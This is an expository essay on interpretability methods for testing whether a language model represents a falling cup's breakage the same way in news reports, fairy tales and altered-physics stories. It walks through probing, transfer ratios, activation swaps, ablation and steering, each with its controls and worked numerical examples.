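A second altered world would test whether the probe detects breakage or only height. In this world, things slow down as they fall, so a short fall ends in a harder impact than a long one. A glass cup breaks after falling two centimetres but survives a fall of two metres. A probe that has learned only to detect "two metres" will rank these texts in the wrong order.

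### Checking the model's answers

The model must first get the accident right in every frame, and the question must be worded the same way each time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small language models the capitals of invented countries. A model that had seen only plain statements completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, but never produced the answer after "- Capital of X:". Earlier practice with other facts in several forms raised its accuracy on the second prompt from zero to 97.7 per cent. Similarly, a model could give a wrong answer about the cup in the fairy tale because the question is phrased in an unfamiliar way, not because it lacks the physics.

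Researchers can then keep only the scenes that the model gets right in all four frames and report how many they dropped. After each story, they should also ask the model about a real cup in the same situation. If the upward-falling tower changes that answer, the model is not keeping the story separate from its factual answers.

### Measuring transfer

The next step is to train a probe for "broken" on news reports and test it on fairy tales. The test can be scored with AUROC, which is the share of pairs, each with one broken-cup text and one whole-cup text, in which the probe scores the broken-cup text higher. Suppose three texts with a broken cup score 5, 3 and 2, and three with a whole cup score 4, 1 and 0. The broken-cup text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

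A low AUROC on fairy tales could just mean that breakage is hard to read there with any probe. The *transfer ratio* allows for this by comparing the probe from news reports with one trained on fairy tales, using the same test texts:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{cross-frame}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within-frame}} - 0.5}$$

Suppose the fairy-tale probe scores 0.93 and the news probe scores 0.88, where chance is 0.5. The ratio of their above-chance scores is 0.38/0.43 = 0.88, so the news probe achieves 88 per cent of the fairy-tale probe's above-chance performance.

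The ratio is unreliable when AUROC is close to 0.5 or close to 1. If the within-frame AUROC is 0.52 and the cross-frame AUROC is 0.53, the ratio is 1.5, which is meaningless. Near 1, AUROC changes little even when the probe separates the classes much less well. For example, hypothetical AUROCs of 0.99 within the frame and 0.95 across frames give a ratio of 0.92, but if the probe's scores follow a bell curve, the gap between broken and whole cups is about 29 per cent smaller across frames.

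The ratio also needs a baseline, because changing the wording alone can rotate a direction. Researchers can get one by calculating the same ratio between two sets of news reports with different openings. If the baseline is 0.90, a ratio of 0.88 for fairy tales means little has been lost beyond the effect of wording.

### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

Taking the reports from newspapers and the fantasy from novels would be a mistake, because the sources differ in much more than frame. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each drawn from a different benchmark. The probes were 100 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Since each benchmark supplied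 only one kind of reasoning, removing information about the source also removed information about the kind of reasoning. The experiment therefore couldn't determine whether the probes had detected the kind of reasoning or only these other differences, and it doesn't show that the model lacks distinct kinds of reasoning.

All four versions of the cup text use the same words, which avoids the crudest vocabulary problem. Their averaged static word vectors are identical, so those vectors must score an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Just leaving out the word "broken" would not have been enough. Barenholtz found that static word vectors could separate sentences about pain from closely matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, and that they passed the checks other researchers had used to rule out word association.

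A classifier could still exploit word order. It could learn that the red cup tends to break when "red" and "two metres" share a clause, then apply this rule to fairy tales without any help from a language model. To prevent this, the training and test texts should describe the fall differently, for instance with "two metres" in one and "from head height" in the other. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, recommends a further baseline, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts. The probe's performance counts only to the extent that it exceeds that classifier's.

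A probe can also learn the task by itself. The usual safeguard is the comparison with random labels, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 and which Barez and colleagues give as a single number:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control labels}}$$

A probe can score well and still do no better than a control. In a test from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) that used only about eight colours, a probe on a Llama model had the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the control probe.

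Fully random labels can be too easy a control to beat. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether patching in a given step of a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer, which a step's position alone partly predicts. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among steps at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another. In the cup experiment, it would make sense to shuffle labels only among texts with the same object and frame, in case vases break more often than mirrors.

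A linear probe can predict that a cup broke even if the model never inferred it. The hidden state might encode that the red cup is glass and, separately, that it fell a long way, without encoding that it broke. The probe can then add the two together. As a check, one could train an identical probe to pick out steel cups that fell a long way, a combination with no particular consequence. If this probe does just as well, the breakage probe is probably combining the two facts itself.

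### When the probe fails

A low transfer ratio is weaker evidence than a high one because, as *Excess Separability* points out, a failed probe shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at the location probed.

The encoding may have moved for reasons unrelated to fiction, as the encoding of the fruit grid did when Matsutani and colleagues added solved examples. Ordinary context may be enough to move it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a direction that was found using isolated words and then applied to the same kind of words in running text. It worked at one depth but did much worse in later layers, where more context had accumulated, although a probe trained on running text still succeeded there. The cup experiment can control for this by keeping the texts equally long and repeating the test with unrelated factual sentences in front of the news reports. If the probe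 fails on those as well, the fairy tale isn't the cause of the failure.

The probe may also have learned a direction that works only in news reports and missed one that works in all four frames. Training one probe on all four, as Ying and colleagues did with their kinds of truth, would help find the general direction. But a joint probe can combine two unrelated encodings, so researchers should train it on three frames and test it on the fourth.

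### Swapping the cups

For the swap, the *recipient* is a fairy tale in which the red cup is glass but has travelled only two centimetres. The *donor* is a text in which it has travelled two metres. Researchers copy the donor's hidden state at the last "cup" into the same place in the fairy tale and measure how far this pushes the model towards "broken":

$$\text{effect} = \left[\log \frac{P(\text{broken})}{P(\text{whole})}\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{broken})}{P(\text{whole})}\right]_{\text{before}}$$

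The *swap ratio* compares a news report with another fairy tale as the donor:

$$\text{swap ratio} = \frac{\text{effect of a donor from the other frame}}{\text{effect of a donor from the same frame}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log ratio starts at −1.0. A fairy-tale donor raises it to 1.4, an effect of 2.4, and a news donor raises it to 0.8, an effect of 1.8. The swap ratio is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. Both donors change the more likely answer from "whole" to "broken".

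Dividing by the same-frame effect matters because the model can still attend to "two centimetres" earlier in the fairy tale, which may weaken the effect of any swap. If even a fairy-tale donor has no effect, the researchers have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong word. They should choose both using only same-frame swaps, before they try a news donor.

The tower where objects fall upward is the most interesting scenario to patch into. If the patch carries only the length of the fall, the model should describe the cup breaking against the ceiling. If the model describes pieces on the floor, the patch also carried information about ordinary gravity.

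A swap can also succeed because it moves something other than the representation of the accident. When Jang and colleagues replaced the hidden state just before the answer with one from a familiar kind of question, accuracy on the unfamiliar kind rose from zero to 96.3 per cent. A random state of the same size did not improve accuracy, but a state from a question about a different fact did. Much of what the swap transferred was therefore a general readiness to answer.

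The control is a news donor in which the red cup also stays whole. It has the same format and frame as the real donor and differs only in the accident. If it raises the log ratio by 0.3, and a fairy-tale donor with a whole cup raises it by 0.1, the corrected swap ratio is (1.8 − 0.3)/(2.4 − 0.1) = 0.65. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in unrelated states and repeating the test on kinds of prompts that weren't used to design it.

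### Swaps that create unnatural states

Patching can put a model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens with several common methods. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate routes through the network that the model doesn't normally use, and can still produce the expected answer.

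Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when researchers swap only the part of a hidden state that lies along one direction. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a broken cup and −1 for a whole one, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in all ordinary text, though the model would answer "broken" if it ever became 1. A whole cup is then $(-1, 0)$ and a broken one $(1, 0)$. Swapping the entire state changes only the first number, so the answer stays "whole", as it should. Swapping only the part along $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

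$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "broken". The researchers would conclude that $u$ is the model's encoding of breakage, although the model uses neither number this way when it processes text.

Measuring how often this happens in practice is hard because nobody knows the true mechanism of a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on the ordinary test prompts and activated only when a patch created an unusual state, so Liu and Chen could tell which successful patches depended on them.

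Checking whether the patched state looked natural did not help detect false successes, in which the patch worked through a planted route. On one of the two tasks, these patched states were, if anything, closer to natural states than those from genuine successes. A better check restricts each later neuron to the range it shows when the model reaches the same answer without a patch, then tests whether the patch still produces that answer. This check detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route drove neurons out of range, but in most cases it did much worse when every neuron stayed in range.

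For the cups, it is safer to start by swapping whole hidden states than by searching for the direction that gives the best result. When Liu and Chen examined the original models, which had no planted routes, no successful whole-state swap relied heavily on out-of-range activity. On one task, when the more visible kinds of route were planted, between 81 and 100 per cent of the successes from direction searches were due to those routes.

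Whole states also carry the frame (whether the text is a fairy tale or a news report). If swapping them turns the fairy tale into a newspaper article, researchers can follow up by swapping only the component along a direction fixed in advance, such as the average difference between the model's states for broken and intact cups in news reports.

### Disabling the neurons behind real physics

Researchers could use the method of Han and colleagues to disable the neurons that matter for the cup in news reports, then let the model continue the fairy tale. If both frames depend on the same neurons, the model should make more physical errors in both. For example, Mara might drink from the shattered cup, while the grammar and the magic stay intact. Disabling an equal number of neurons that matter for language or social reasoning would show how much of the damage is specific to physics.

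In a free continuation, a model can avoid a physical mistake by writing about the moonlight instead, so it is safer to also score the word after "The red cup is now".

One could also ablate the direction that the probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often removes very little of the information. In experiments on small networks that tracked things such as the depth of nested brackets, Jiang removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did as well as the old one, scoring 0.988 in one case, compared with 0.987 before. If the network still performs well after the ablation, that is therefore weak evidence that it didn't need the information, and a drop in performance may only mean that a later layer happened to read the copy that was removed.

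Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, where that was possible. This reduced the accuracy of two small pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. The information was easiest to read several layers after the layer where removing it reduced accuracy most. So in the cup experiment, the layer where the probe works best may well be the wrong one to ablate.

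### Steering reality status

The last test looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that represents whether a story is presented as real. Subtracting the average hidden state in fairy tales from the average in news reports, at the same word of the same accident, gives a candidate. The accident cancels out because it is identical in both. Adding this direction to the hidden states while the model reads the fairy tale should change its answer about whether the accident happened, but not its answer about the red cup.

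The upward-falling tower is an exception. If a model decides which physical laws apply based on whether a scenario is real, steering its representation of the tower towards "real" might reasonably make it predict that the pieces fall to the floor.

The direction might still track newspaper style rather than reality. An opening such as "This newspaper hoax describes what happened when Mara visited the old tower" would help to separate the two, because the event didn't happen but the text is still a newspaper story. If the direction tracks reality status, it should place the hoax near the short story.

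Steering experiments also need random directions of equal strength for comparison, because a recovery rate can look like an effect on its own. When Sahoo and colleagues steered a model between kinds of reasoning, 40.0 per cent of its answers recovered, compared with 31.7 per cent for random directions. Their p-value of 0.286 implies that about five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one.

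Steering along the direction for reality status is likely to have side effects. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found that the directions for validity and plausibility were very similar in the layers where steering worked best. If the directions for reality status and breakage overlap in the same way, steering along the reality direction will also shift the model along the breakage direction. Researchers can subtract the overlapping part, $v' = v - (v^\top u)\,u$, where $v$ is the direction for reality status and $u$ is the direction for breakage, scaled to length 1. If the cup still mends itself in the model's output when they steer along $v'$, a simple overlap between the two directions doesn't explain the result.

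### What each answer predicts

The four possible answers, from one unmarked encoding to mere text regularities, lead to different patterns across these tests.

| Test | One encoding, unmarked | One encoding plus a reality signal | Separate encodings | Text regularities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Right about the cup; stories leak into answers about real cups | Right about the cup; no leak | Right wherever the model has learned that frame's physics | Right for familiar scenes, poor with dorvels and altered laws |
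| Transfer ratio | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Undefined, because the within-frame AUROC is near 0.5 too |
| Swap ratio | Near 1 | Near 1, and the fairy tale stays a fairy tale | Near 0, or the frame moves with the accident | No stable value; swaps change wording more than outcomes |
| Ablation | Physics worsens in both frames | Physics worsens in both frames | Physics worsens mainly in news reports | Damage follows shared vocabulary |
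| Steering | Style changes, but not whether the accident happened | "Did it happen?" changes and the cup stays broken | The answer about the cup changes too, or becomes erratic | Genre words change |

The first two columns differ only in the leak and the response to steering, so probes and swaps for breakage can't distinguish between them, no matter how well those tests work.

Mixed results are easy to misread. If the transfer ratio is near 1 but the swap ratio is near 0, the model encodes breakage the same way in the fairy tale but doesn't use that code there, at least at that word and layer. If transfer fails but whole-state swaps work, the probe has probably learned something specific to news reports and missed what both frames share.

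An intermediate swap ratio is also ambiguous. A ratio of 0.75 could mean that every scene keeps three quarters of the effect, or that three quarters of the scenes keep all of it and the rest keep none. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting the ratio for each scene. Height, material and the direction of gravity also need separate ratios, because a model might encode brittleness the same way in every scene but encode "down" differently for the tower.
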